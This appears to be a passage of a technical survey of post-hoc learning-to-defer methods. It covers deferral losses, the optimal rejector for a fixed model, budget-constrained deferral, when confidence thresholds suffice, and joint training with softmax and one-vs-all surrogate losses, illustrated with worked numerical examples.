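# Post-hoc deferral rules for frozen foundation models

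## What it means to add a deferral rule to a fixed model

A deferral rule decides, case by case, whether to use an AI system's own answer or pass the case to a human or a stronger model. Researchers study such rules under the name "learning to defer". A developer can train the rule together with the answering model, or add it later to a model whose weights (the numbers that training sets) no longer change. A rule added later is usually called "post-hoc", and developers who build on a large commercial language model can normally add only this kind.

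For example, doctors examine photographs of the back of the eye for signs of diabetic retinopathy, a disease in which high blood sugar damages the vessels of the retina. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) took a neural network trained to grade such photographs, treated it as fixed, and asked which photographs it should grade alone. The network is the predictor, h; the doctors who grade the remaining photographs are the expert; and the rule that picks the photographs for them is the rejector, r. The deferral cost is the doctors' time, which Raghu and colleagues express as a total budget of human effort. Much of the later work instead sets a fixed cost c for each consultation.

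The doctors made errors on roughly 5.5% of the photographs and the network on 4%, but dividing the photographs between them reduced the error rate to roughly 3.5%. The doctors could help despite being less accurate overall because the network's errors were very unevenly spread. It made none on about 40% of the photographs and had a much higher error rate than its average on a small group. Some of the gain came from using several doctors' opinions on the photographs that weren't automated, since automating the easy ones freed the doctors' time.

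### The deferral loss

A single quantity, the deferral loss, scores predictor, rejector and expert together. In the form that Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give it, with slightly simpler symbols, it is

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r(x))\,\ell(h(x), y) + r(x)\,\ell(e(x), y)\big] + c \cdot \Pr[r(x) = 1]$$

Here x is a case, y its correct answer, h(x) the predictor's answer and e(x) the expert's. The rejector r(x) equals 1 when the case is sent to the expert and 0 when the predictor answers it. The function ℓ measures how bad an answer is; in the simplest version it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over all cases.

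For any one case, r(x) sets one of the two terms in the bracket to zero, so a kept case contributes only the predictor's error and a deferred case only the expert's. The last term adds the penalty c multiplied by the deferral rate, the share of cases that go to the expert. Each error counts as 1, so c is measured in errors. Setting c to 0.02 means that 50 consultations are as bad as one wrong answer.

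An example with invented numbers shows how the terms trade off. Suppose a network alone gets 40 of 1,000 photographs wrong, a loss of 0.040. A rejector sends 200 of the 1,000 to a doctor, who makes 15 errors on them, and the network makes 10 errors on the 800 it keeps. The errors contribute 0.025, and at c = 0.02 the consultations add 0.004, so the loss falls to 0.029. At c = 0.1 the same rejector would produce a loss of 0.045, which is worse than never deferring. This rejector lowers the loss only when c is below 0.075.

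Two conventions in this formula vary across the literature. The first is that it counts the predictor's and the expert's mistakes equally, which a hospital might not want. Raghu and colleagues also consider a version that multiplies the algorithm's errors by an extra weight. The second is the meaning of c. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) uses c for the whole penalty for deferring, which is α times the expert's error plus a further penalty β. Setting α to 1 gives the loss above, with β in place of c. If α is 0, deferring incurs only β, whether or not the expert is wrong.

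Ignoring the expert's mistakes reduces the problem to an older one, learning to reject, in which the model may abstain for a fixed penalty regardless of what happens next. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proved that learning to reject is a special case of deferral in which the expert is equally reliable on all cases. If the expert errs on 5% of every type of case and c is 0.02, deferring always has an expected loss of 0.07, so only the predictor's uncertainty matters. Real experts are more reliable on some cases than others. Madras and colleagues imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. A rule based only on the model's uncertainty would defer those cases to the doctor, and the patients would be worse off. The best rule for a fixed h therefore compares the two expected errors on each case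 and defers when the model's exceeds the expert's by at least c.

### Changing both functions or only one

One-stage training searches for the pair (h, r) with the lowest deferral loss, so it changes the predictor as well as the rejector. This can help because the formula gives the predictor's error a weight of zero wherever r(x) is 1, so training can let h do worse on those cases in order to fit the others better. Two-stage training takes a finished predictor and searches only over r. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) makes the same distinction, between methods that learn prediction and deferral jointly and methods that learn "a defer rule or router on top of the frozen predictor". In both designs the deferral loss jumps between values and is hard to minimise directly, so training usually minimises a smoother surrogate loss.

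With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the two-stage design cannot outperform one-stage training, provided that the one-stage family of predictors includes the fixed model h. The two-stage design searches only pairs of a predictor and a deferral rule that contain h, and one-stage training can also choose any of those pairs. This does not establish how much the two designs differ in practice.

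The second stage can be simple. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) trains four candidate rejectors: two built from decision trees (XGBoost and a random forest) and two multi-layer perceptrons, a plain type of neural network. One perceptron learns from a surrogate loss based on the one by Mao and colleagues, and the other directly models whether the expert will be correct.

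Terminology varies between papers. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, calls the two-stage design "staged learning". Madras and colleagues call their framework "two-stage" because the model decides first and then the human, but one of their methods trains the model and the rule together. Mao and colleagues apply "post-hoc" to an iterative method that refits the predictor in every round. Below, "two-stage" and "post-hoc" both mean that h does not change.

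The developer also chooses whether the rejector is a separate function with its own parameters or an extra output of the predictor. With an extra output, a ten-class classifier gets an eleventh score for "defer", and the case goes to the expert when that score is the highest. One-stage methods often use an extra output, but Soen and colleagues treat this choice as independent of whether the method is one-stage. Mao and colleagues show how to combine extra outputs with a fixed model by leaving the class scores unchanged, adding one score for each expert, and training only the added scores. A case goes to an expert whose score is higher than the best class score. This works only if the developer can read the class scores.

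Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, classify rejectors by how they interact with the predictor when the system runs. A separated rejector uses the case but nothing from the predictor, a dependent rejector also uses the predictor's output, and an integrated rejector forms one model with the predictor. They note that developers can add a separated or dependent rejector to an existing model. Building an integrated rejector requires extensive knowledge of the predictor and may require a new training algorithm.

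### Why the predictor usually stays fixed

The technical literature most often cites the cost of retraining as the reason to keep the model fixed. Mao and colleagues point out that a predictor such as a large language model already exists before anyone considers deferral, and that retraining it together with a deferral function could take weeks or months. Soen and colleagues call retraining modern pretrained models "prohibitively expensive". One-stage training also ties the predictor to a particular expert and a particular price for consulting that expert. If either changes, the best combination of predictor and deferral function changes too, and in principle both must be retrained from scratch.

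Many developers could not retrain the model even if they had the money, because the company that owns it keeps the weights and offers access through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. These developers can add a deferral rule to the model, but they cannot train its weights to minimise a deferral loss.

Some models stay fixed because their users don't want to change them. A hospital that has validated a diagnostic network on its own patients knows the network's error rates, and would have to validate it again if the weights changed. A rejector leaves the network's answers unchanged and affects only which of them reach the patient without going through a doctor.

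The model is fixed only for the developer who builds the deferral rule. The owner of a model behind an API can still replace it, and the rejector may then be out of date. *Learning to Reject with a Fixed Predictor* (2023), a study of abstention on a text-rewriting task, shows that replacing the model can undo a lot of work. Many different outputs can be correct in language tasks, so a reference answer isn't enough to tell whether the model's output was good. Somebody has to judge that output, often by hand, and the judgements apply only to that model, so a new model needs new judgements.

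### What the rejector can read

A developer who cannot change a model may still be able to inspect it to some degree. Punzi and colleagues note that a rejector may have access to the inputs only, to the predictor's outputs as well, or even to the predictor's architecture and parameters. With a language model, the developer in practice has access to the weights, to the output probabilities, or only to the text.

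A developer who has the model's weights can run it on their own machines and feed its internal activations to the rejector. This developer leaves h unchanged by choice and could later decide to modify it.

Output probabilities give the developer a number for each possible answer or each piece of generated text. This is enough for a confidence threshold, which defers whenever the predictor's confidence falls below a set value. The simplest rule that Raghu and colleagues tried also needs only these probabilities. It measures doubt as m(1 − m), where m is the network's probability that the disease is present. This product is largest at m = 0.5 and falls to zero as the network approaches certainty. Madras and colleagues describe a variant with two thresholds, which a developer can fit to an existing yes-or-no classifier. Scores below the lower threshold mean "no", scores above the upper one mean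 "yes", and cases in between go to the expert. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that all such rules depend heavily on how good these probabilities are.

When the model returns only text, the developer has to construct a confidence score. A common way is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, though each repetition requires another call to the model. Punzi and colleagues describe the same idea for classifiers that return only a class label.

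A rejector that reads only the input works at all three levels, and it can avoid running the predictor on cases that will go to the expert anyway. Hendrickx and colleagues consider it often inferior because it cannot always exploit the predictor's mistakes, and they find that developers typically use it only to catch inputs unlike the training data. That criticism applies much less once the developer trains the rejector on a record of the predictor's mistakes. Raghu and colleagues trained separate models to estimate the network's error and the doctors' error on each photograph, and these improved on m(1 − m).

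### From the reject option to two-stage training

The idea predates modern machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine for reading printed characters that wear or noise had damaged. It had one channel for each character and a rejection channel for characters it should not try to name. Chow chose the decisions that minimise expected risk, and also considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error and rejection rates. Both papers assume that the designer knows the relevant probabilities, but a trained model supplies only estimates of them.

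Most methods before *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) rejected a case when the predictor's score was close to its decision boundary. The paper gives an example where this rule fails. The cases lie along a line, the best available predictor splits the line at one point, and the cases that should be rejected all lie beyond a second point, on one side. A confidence threshold can only reject a band centred on the predictor's own boundary, so no threshold produces the right region. The paper proposes learning a separate rejector at the same time as the predictor, with a fixed cost c for each rejection.

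Madras and colleagues then dropped the fixed penalty for deferring and instead considered an expert who can be wrong. Their experiments used partly simulated data and three kinds of decision-maker: one highly accurate, one strongly biased, and one unreliable on some subgroups. In each setting, a model that took the decision-maker's weaknesses into account made the whole system's decisions more accurate or fairer.

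Two-stage training predates Cortes and colleagues, who mention earlier work on learning under budget constraints that first fixed a classifier and then learned a rejection function. They set that work aside as a different problem. Large pretrained models made the two-stage setting the usual one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits the two-stage analysis to Mao and colleagues, whose 2023 paper opens with the errors and running costs of language models. Their experiments used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two standard collections of small images. Mao's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, calls the two-stage setting "crucial in practice" and develops it alongside the one-stage theory.

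Neither design has displaced the other. Punzi and colleagues report results by Charusaie and colleagues (2022) showing that training in stages is suboptimal compared with joint training, but can perform better when the expert has labelled only a small part of the data, because the predictor can still learn from all of it. For a developer whose model is already fixed, the remaining questions are how much accuracy is lost by fixing h and which of the guarantees proved for jointly trained systems still hold when only r can change.

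## The best deferral rule for a model that cannot change

With the predictor h fixed, the deferral loss depends only on the rejector r, and the best rejector compares the difference between the two expected errors with c. Nobody knows these errors exactly in practice, so the rule is mostly a standard for evaluating rejectors that estimate them.

### Deriving the rule

As before, each wrong answer counts as 1. The predictor is right on case x with probability p_h(x), and the expert is right with probability p_e(x). Both probabilities are averages over whatever x does not determine. For example, two photographs with the same visible features can have different correct grades, and two doctors can disagree about the same photograph.

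Keeping case x has an expected loss of 1 − p_h(x), and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − p_e(x) + c. The deferral loss is therefore

$$L(h, r) = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - p_h(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\big(c - (p_e(x) - p_h(x))\big)\big]$$

The first term is the error rate of the predictor alone, which r cannot change. In the second term, each case contributes separately. Setting r(x) to 1 adds c − (p_e(x) − p_h(x)) to the loss, so it helps only when that quantity is negative. The best rule is

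$$r^*(x) = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad p_e(x) - p_h(x) > c, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The difference p_e(x) − p_h(x) is called the gap below. If it equals c exactly, keeping and deferring are equally good.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove this result for cascades in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023). In a cascade, a small model answers first and a larger one takes over on some cases. They describe the result as a simple generalisation of one by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), who left out c. The result also extends to several experts with different prices, where the best choice for each case is the model or expert with the lowest sum of error probability and price.

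The rule also holds for other measures of error, with expected losses in place of error probabilities. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves this version and warns against comparing the model with the average of several people's answers. When the loss is the squared error, the loss of the average answer is lower than the expected loss of a single person's answer. A developer who uses the average will therefore underestimate the error of the one person who receives the case, and will defer too often.

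### An example with contracts

A company uses a model to check contracts and can pass any of them to a human reviewer. Of the contracts, 60% are short and 40% are long. The model is right on 90% of the short ones and 50% of the long ones, and the human on 92% and 60%. The deferral cost c is 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.)

The gap is less than c on short contracts (0.02) and more than c on long ones (0.10), so the best rule defers only the long contracts. The table compares it with the other three rules that treat all contracts of the same length alike. The score is the accuracy minus the cost of the consultations, which equals 1 minus the deferral loss.

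| Contracts deferred | Deferral rate | Accuracy | Score at c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 0 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Long only | 0.4 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| Short only | 0.6 | 0.752 | 0.722 |
| All (human alone) | 1 | 0.792 | 0.742 |

The human alone is the most accurate option, because this human is better than the model on both kinds of contract. The best rule is 1.2 points less accurate but avoids 60% of the consultations. Its score of 0.76 is the highest possible for this model if the rejector uses only the length of a contract. A rejector that could also identify which long contracts the model gets wrong might score higher, and so might a retrained model.

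### What a wrong decision costs

The same calculation gives the excess risk of any other rejector, meaning the difference between its deferral loss and that of the best rule. In a slightly rearranged form, the formula that Jitkrittum and colleagues derive is

$$L(h, r) - L(h, r^*) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[r(x) \neq r^*(x)]\;\big|\,p_e(x) - p_h(x) - c\,\big|\big]$$

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so only wrong decisions add to the loss, each by the distance between the gap and c. Keeping the long contracts loses 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 on each of them. They make up 40% of the total, so the score falls by 0.02, from 0.76 to 0.74. Deferring the short contracts as well as the long ones loses 0.03 on 60% of the total, or 0.018, which lowers the score to 0.742, the same as the human alone.

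By this formula, an error in the estimated gap matters only when it moves the estimate across c. A small error can do that only where the gap is close to c, and there a wrong decision adds little loss. If the estimate is never off by more than 0.01, a rejector that compares it with c can lose at most 0.01 in total. Large losses come from estimates that are badly wrong on many cases.

### A limit on deferrals instead of a price

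Many organisations have no price for a consultation but do have a fixed number of reviewers. Their problem is to make as few errors as possible while deferring at most a share b of the cases. The best rule turns out to have the same form, with a different threshold. Okati and colleagues prove that it defers when the gap exceeds a value t, given by

$$t = \arg\min_{\tau \ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\tau b + \max(p_e(x) - p_h(x) - \tau,\, 0)\big]$$

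The proof introduces an artificial penalty τ for each deferral. For any given τ, this is the problem already solved, with τ in place of c, so the best rule defers the cases whose gap exceeds τ. To find the best τ, the proof differentiates the expression above. The derivative is b minus the share of cases whose gap exceeds τ, so it is zero when the rule uses the budget exactly. If the expert is better than the predictor on fewer than a share b of the cases, the best τ is zero and part of the budget stays unused, because further deferrals would not reduce errors.

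Soen and colleagues describe the same link from the other direction, with c acting as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight that enforces a limit in constrained optimisation. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) extends the argument to several limits at once by generalising the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical statistical result about the best test with a limited rate of false alarms.

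With a price, the decision on a contract depends only on that contract, whereas with a limit it also depends on the others, so t may have to rise if the share of long contracts rises. A limit can also be impossible to meet exactly with a threshold alone. If the company can send only 20% of its contracts to the human, it should send half of the long ones, but these all have the same gap, so the company would have to choose among them at random. Because of problems like this, the equivalence between price and limit needs mild assumptions about the distribution of cases.

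A deferral curve plots the combined accuracy of predictor and expert against the deferral rate, and it shows the solution to both versions of the problem. In the contract example, the best curve starts at 0.74, rises to 0.78 at a deferral rate of 0.4, and ends at 0.792. Its slope is 0.10 on the first stretch and 0.02 on the second, which are the gaps between expert and predictor accuracy on long and short contracts. A developer with a price c per deferral stops where the slope drops below c, and one with a limit b on the deferral rate stops at b or at the top of the curve, whichever comes first.

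### When a confidence threshold is enough

A confidence threshold ignores the expert. It defers the cases on which the predictor is least confident, while the best rule defers those where the expert's advantage over the predictor is largest. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the two rules have the same deferral curve if ranking the cases by p_h(x) gives the same order as ranking them by p_h(x) − p_e(x). This is because each rule defers the lowest-ranked share of cases at any deferral rate, and these are the same cases when the rankings agree.

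The condition holds in the special case of learning to reject, where the expert is equally reliable on everything. It can also hold when the same cases are hard for both the expert and the predictor, provided the expert's accuracy falls less steeply. In the contract example, the human's accuracy drops by 32 points from short to long contracts and the model's by 40, so the order is right. If the model's confidence matches its accuracy, any threshold between 50% and 90% defers exactly the long contracts.

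The lemma is about the predictor's true probability of being right, but a real threshold uses the confidence that the model reports. Only the ranking matters, so a model can overstate its confidence everywhere without harm as long as its less confident answers are less reliable. The lemma compares whole curves and does not determine where on the curve to stop. To choose a threshold for a given c, the developer still needs to know something about the expert's accuracy.

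How often the condition roughly holds is an empirical question. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) uses a formula that helps here. Let d be the deferral rate, and let e_h and e_e be the overall error rates of predictor and expert. The error rate of the two together is

$$(1 - d)\,e_h + d\,e_e - \mathrm{Cov}(r, \text{predictor errs}) + \mathrm{Cov}(r, \text{expert errs})$$

The first two terms are the error rate under random deferral. The covariances measure how far the rule concentrates deferrals on cases the predictor gets wrong, which lowers the error rate, and on cases the expert gets wrong, which raises it. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* reports that in practice the larger model's covariance is much smaller than the smaller model's. If so, a threshold that finds the small model's errors is close to the best available rule. In a cascade from October 2026, *Calibrated Evidence Inference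 With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) detected no difference between deferring by top probability and by a learned rule.

This may not last. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models make correlated errors, and more so when the models are more accurate or come from the same developer. However, it mainly measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err, which is only indirect evidence that they fail on the same questions.

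### Experts who are good at only some cases

Suppose the human in the contract example is right on only 45% of long contracts instead of 60%, and nothing else changes. The model's confidence is still lowest on the long contracts, so the same threshold still defers them. The score is now 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 0.70, which is lower than the 0.74 the model scores alone. Sending a random 40% of contracts to the human would also score higher, because the human's errors are now more concentrated on long contracts than the model's are.

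The human's accuracy now drops by 47 points from short to long contracts, more than the model's 40, so the two rankings disagree. At c = 0.05 the best rule is never to defer, and a developer can still get that from a threshold by setting it below 50%. If consultations are free, the best rule is to defer only the short contracts, for an accuracy of 0.752. A threshold can only defer nothing, the long contracts or everything, with accuracies of 0.74, 0.72 and 0.732. A rejector that uses the same confidence but can defer the *more* confident cases could reach 0.752, so a trained rejector may beat a threshold without any extra information about the case.

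Jitkrittum and colleagues produced this failure with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A small network trained on all the classes could defer to a larger one trained on all the dog photographs and a varying share of the rest. They compared a threshold on the small network's confidence with a rule that subtracts the small network's confidence from the larger one's. The two rules performed about equally well when the larger network had seen all the other photographs. When it had seen only 4% or 2% of them, the threshold deferred photographs that the larger network could not classify. The subtraction rule was clearly more accurate in these cases because it deferred mainly dog photographs.

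That rule has to run the expert on every case, which defeats the purpose of deferring. The expert's confidence can also be misleading. A network trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident about photographs of other things. In later experiments by Soen and colleagues, the confidence threshold also did extremely badly with an expert that specialized in images of skin lesions.

An expert that is weaker than the predictor overall can cause a milder version of the same problem. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model that plays games defers its least confident decisions to a slower reasoning model. When the slower model was weaker, deferring the trained fast model's decisions by confidence was better than deferring at random, but it never raised accuracy above the fast model's own. Beating random deferral, a common baseline in this literature, therefore does not show that deferring is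 worthwhile.

### Noisy labels and questions that nobody can answer

Confidence is also low where the answer is unpredictable. Suppose some cases carry a label drawn uniformly at random from L classes. The predictor and the expert are each right with probability 1/L, so the gap is zero and deferring adds the penalty c without improving accuracy. A confidence threshold still sends these cases to the expert first. Jitkrittum and colleagues randomised the training labels of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images, and the threshold used much of its deferral budget on images that the second network classified equally badly. They saw the same weakness on a dataset with real labelling errors.

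Language models have a related problem with questions that are ambiguous or have several valid answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) finds that when a question has several valid answers, standard uncertainty scores rise even on correct responses, so a threshold would defer cases that need no help. When a question is ambiguous, the model often picks one reading and answers with apparent confidence. Its uncertainty is then lower than on questions it gets wrong, so a threshold would tend not to defer the case. A threshold can therefore cause both unnecessary and missed deferrals on these questions, whereas random labels cause only unnecessary ones.

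Both models can fail together even when the labels are correct. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) paired small language models with larger ones from the same family and tested them in four languages. They measured how well low confidence picked out the errors that the larger model would correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.705 for classifying texts by topic and 0.612 for reading comprehension, but only 0.510 for a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. On those questions, both models were wrong 64% to 67% of the time.

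Shared failure is only part of the explanation. The small models were also wrong on 63% to 86% of the reasoning questions they were most confident about (the top fifth). When half of the questions went to the larger model, the confidence threshold gave an accuracy of 20% to 25%, while a perfect choice of which half to send would have given 33% to 36%. Better deferral could therefore have corrected many more errors. All of these models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger ones may well behave differently.

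Even a confidence score that does rank the predictor's errors may help little when the expert makes the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) studies cheap models that grade written work and pass uncertain verdicts to a fallback judge. Such a pair can be more accurate than the fallback judge alone only if the cheap model keeps cases that it gets right and the fallback judge gets wrong. One of the cheap models had at most 14 such cases in each main test set.

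### Changes after deployment

A model's confidence reflects its training data and can become a poor guide to deferral when the test cases differ from that data. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes had 500 images and the rest only 50, then tested them on equal numbers of each. The larger network's accuracy advantage was greater on the rare classes. The small network's confidence did not reflect this well, and confidence thresholding fell further behind trained rejectors as the number of rare classes grew.

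The expert can change as well. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) derives the best rule for an expert whose reliability varies over time, assuming no deferral cost. The comparison is the same as before, except that p_e(x) now depends on the date. A confidence threshold cannot respond to this change because it depends only on the predictor's confidence, which stays the same. If overwork or staff turnover gradually lowers the accuracy of the human who checks long contracts from 60% to 45%, the threshold will keep sending them the same contracts while the score falls from 0.76 to 0.70. The company will notice only if it keeps checking the human's answers too.

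## Training the model and the deferral rule together

A rejector added to a fixed model can only determine which of the model's errors remain in the system's output. One-stage training, which fits the model and the rejector together, can also shift the model's errors to cases that the expert will take, where they don't affect that output.

In the contract example, the model was right on 90% of short contracts and 50% of long ones, and the best rule scored 0.76 by deferring the long ones. Suppose that retraining raises the model's accuracy on short contracts to 93% and lowers it on long ones to 40%. The model's own accuracy falls from 0.74 to 0.718. But the human still handles the long contracts, with 60% accuracy and a penalty of 0.05 per deferral, so the combined score rises to 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.778.

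### When retraining can help

This trade is worth making only if the model can't do well on both kinds of contract. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if the predictor could be any function, the best one would give the most probable label on every case, whether or not an expert was available. Joint training can therefore help only when the model is limited by its size or by the amount of data.

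They illustrate this with two groups of cases and a predictor that can only separate classes with a straight line. The expert classifies the larger group perfectly. A line fitted to all the data would probably fail to separate the classes in either group, because the larger group needs a curved boundary and information that the predictor lacks. Joint training can fit the line to the smaller group alone and let the rejector send the larger group to the expert.

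Okati and colleagues give a more general condition. When a model is trained on all cases until the average gradient (the direction in which changing the weights would alter the loss fastest) is zero, the contributions of the kept and deferred cases cancel. If the deferred cases' contribution is not zero, the kept cases' contribution isn't either. A small change to the weights would then lower the loss on the kept cases, so the best model to use alone is not the best model to use with an expert. A very large network that fits nearly all its training data may have almost no gradient left on either group, in which case the condition guarantees little improvement.

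### Surrogate losses and consistency

The deferral loss has no useful gradients for training a neural network, because a slight change to the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. One-stage methods therefore minimise a surrogate loss instead, which is a smooth function of the model's scores.

A surrogate is only useful if minimising it also produces good deferral decisions. The standard requirement is consistency, often called Bayes-consistency. Let S(g) be the average surrogate loss of a set of scoring functions g, and let h and r be the predictor and rejector that those scores define. The surrogate is consistent if, for any sequence of scoring functions g₁, g₂, …,

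$$S(g_n) \to \inf_{g} S(g) \quad \text{implies} \quad L(h_n, r_n) \to \inf_{h,\,r} L(h, r)$$

where both lowest values range over all possible functions. In words, driving the surrogate to its minimum also drives the deferral loss to its minimum. The definition says nothing about how much data this takes, or about what happens when the model is a particular network that cannot represent every function. Both omissions turn out to matter.

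### The softmax loss with a "defer" class

Mozannar and Sontag use the extra "defer" output described earlier, which sends a case to the expert when its score, g_⊥, is the highest. The softmax function turns this score and the K class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Writing q_k for the output of class k and q_⊥ for the output of "defer", their loss on one case is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[e(x) = y]\,\log q_\perp$$

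If the expert was wrong, the loss reduces to its first term, the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers. If the expert was right, training raises the scores of both the correct class and the "defer" output. The method needs only a record of the expert's answers on the training cases, one extra output and a different loss function, so it adds almost no computation.

To see why the loss is consistent, average it over everything that x does not determine. Class k then has weight P(y = k | x), and "defer" has weight p_e(x), the probability that the expert is right. The weights add up to 1 + p_e(x), and the average loss is lowest when the outputs are proportional to them:

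$$q_k = \frac{P(y = k \mid x)}{1 + p_e(x)}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{p_e(x)}{1 + p_e(x)}$$

Suppose the most probable class has probability 0.5 and the expert is right 60% of the time. The ideal outputs are about 0.31 for the class and 0.375 for "defer", so the case goes to the expert, which is the correct decision when consultations are free. The loss that gives these outputs was the first consistent loss for deferral with more than two classes.

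The first term of the loss never disappears, though, so the predictor keeps training on cases that the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag add an optional weight α that multiplies this term when the expert is right. Setting α below 1 shifts the predictor's training towards cases the expert gets wrong, which is the purpose of joint training, but the loss is consistent only when α is 1.

### The one-versus-all loss

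The formula for q_⊥ implies that a developer can recover the expert's probability of being right as q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥). Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that the softmax allows q_⊥ to exceed one half, which makes this ratio greater than 1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The recovered value exceeded 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

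Their alternative replaces the softmax with K + 1 separate yes-or-no classifiers. With φ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)), which is small when z is large and positive, the loss is

$$\phi(g_y) + \sum_{k \neq y} \phi(-g_k) + \mathbf{1}[e(x) = y]\,\phi(g_\perp) + \mathbf{1}[e(x) \neq y]\,\phi(-g_\perp)$$

The first two terms raise the score of the correct class and lower those of all other classes. The last two train the "defer" score to predict whether the expert will be right, so 1 / (1 + e^(−g_⊥)) is a direct estimate of p_e(x) and always lies between 0 and 1. The deferral rule is unchanged, and this loss is also consistent.

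On CIFAR-10, the average difference between the expert's estimated and actual accuracy fell from 7.58 to 3.01 percentage points, even though Verma and Nalisnick had capped the softmax estimates at 1. Accuracy was comparable to or better than with the softmax loss. The disadvantage is that the class estimates no longer have to add up to 1.

### Training only on the cases the model keeps

Okati and colleagues take the idea of joint training more literally and remove deferred cases from the predictor's training altogether. The difficulty is circular, since the best rejector depends on the predictor and the best predictor depends on the rejector. Their algorithm alternates between the two, given a limit b on the share of deferred cases:

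1. Start with a predictor that has to handle every case.
2. For each batch of training cases, compute the predictor's loss minus the expert's loss, and rank the cases by this difference.
3. Keep the cases with the lowest differences: a share 1 − b of the batch, or more if the predictor beats the expert on more than that.
4. Update the predictor's weights using the kept cases only, then return to step 2 with the next batch.
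5. After the last round, train a separate rejector to imitate the resulting division of cases.

The update in step 4 follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - r(x))\,\nabla_\theta\, \ell(h_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

where θ stands for the predictor's weights and r is the current best rejector. The factor 1 − r(x) is zero on every deferred case. Step 5 is necessary because the ranking uses the correct answer and the expert's answer, and neither is available when a new case arrives.

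Okati and colleagues prove that each round lowers the deferral loss if the steps are small enough. For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global one, they also bound how far the final result can be from the best possible one. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the method is only guaranteed to reach a local minimum for them. The proofs also assume the ideal division of cases, which the rejector trained in step 5 only approximates. On a set of tweets and a set of galaxy images, this algorithm reached the lowest error of the five methods compared.

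In a small synthetic experiment, the data follow an S-shaped curve that is steep in some intervals and shallow in others, but the predictor can only produce a curve of one steepness. Trained on all the data, the predictor has an average squared error of 0.0053, which falls to 0.0020 when the best deferral rule is added. The alternating algorithm produces a predictor that is very accurate in some intervals and far off in the others, which go to the expert, and the combined error is 0.0009.

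This second predictor is also less safe to reuse. When Okati and colleagues combined it with the deferral rule that was best for the first predictor, the error rose to 0.0031, higher than the first predictor's error with the same rule. A jointly trained model can therefore fail badly if the expert leaves or another team connects it to a different rejector.

### Underfitting when the expert has a price

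The softmax and one-versus-all losses above contain no deferral cost c. Mozannar and Sontag's construction can include one, but Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) found in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that including the cost damages the predictor.

The construction gives each possible action a weight equal to the highest possible cost minus the cost of that action. A wrong answer by the predictor costs 1. Deferring costs c if the expert is right and 1 + c if the expert is wrong, so the highest possible cost is 1 + c. The correct class therefore gets weight 1 + c, "defer" gets weight 1 when the expert is right and 0 otherwise, and every wrong class gets weight c. The loss becomes

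$$-\log q_y \;-\; c \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log q_k \;-\; \mathbf{1}[e(x) = y]\,\log q_\perp$$

The middle term rewards the network for giving probability to every class, including all the wrong ones. This is a strong form of label smoothing, a technique that deliberately makes training labels less certain. Where the expert is sure to be wrong, the ideal output for class k is

$$q_k = \frac{P(y = k \mid x) + c}{1 + Kc}$$

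If a case's label is certain, the ideal output for the correct class is 1 when there is no cost. With 100 classes and a cost of 0.1, it falls to 1.1 / 11 = 0.10. Each of the other 99 classes gets 0.1 / 11 ≈ 0.009, so together the wrong classes hold 90% of the probability. The problem grows with the number of classes: with only 10, the same cost gives 0.55 for the correct class and 0.05 for each wrong one.

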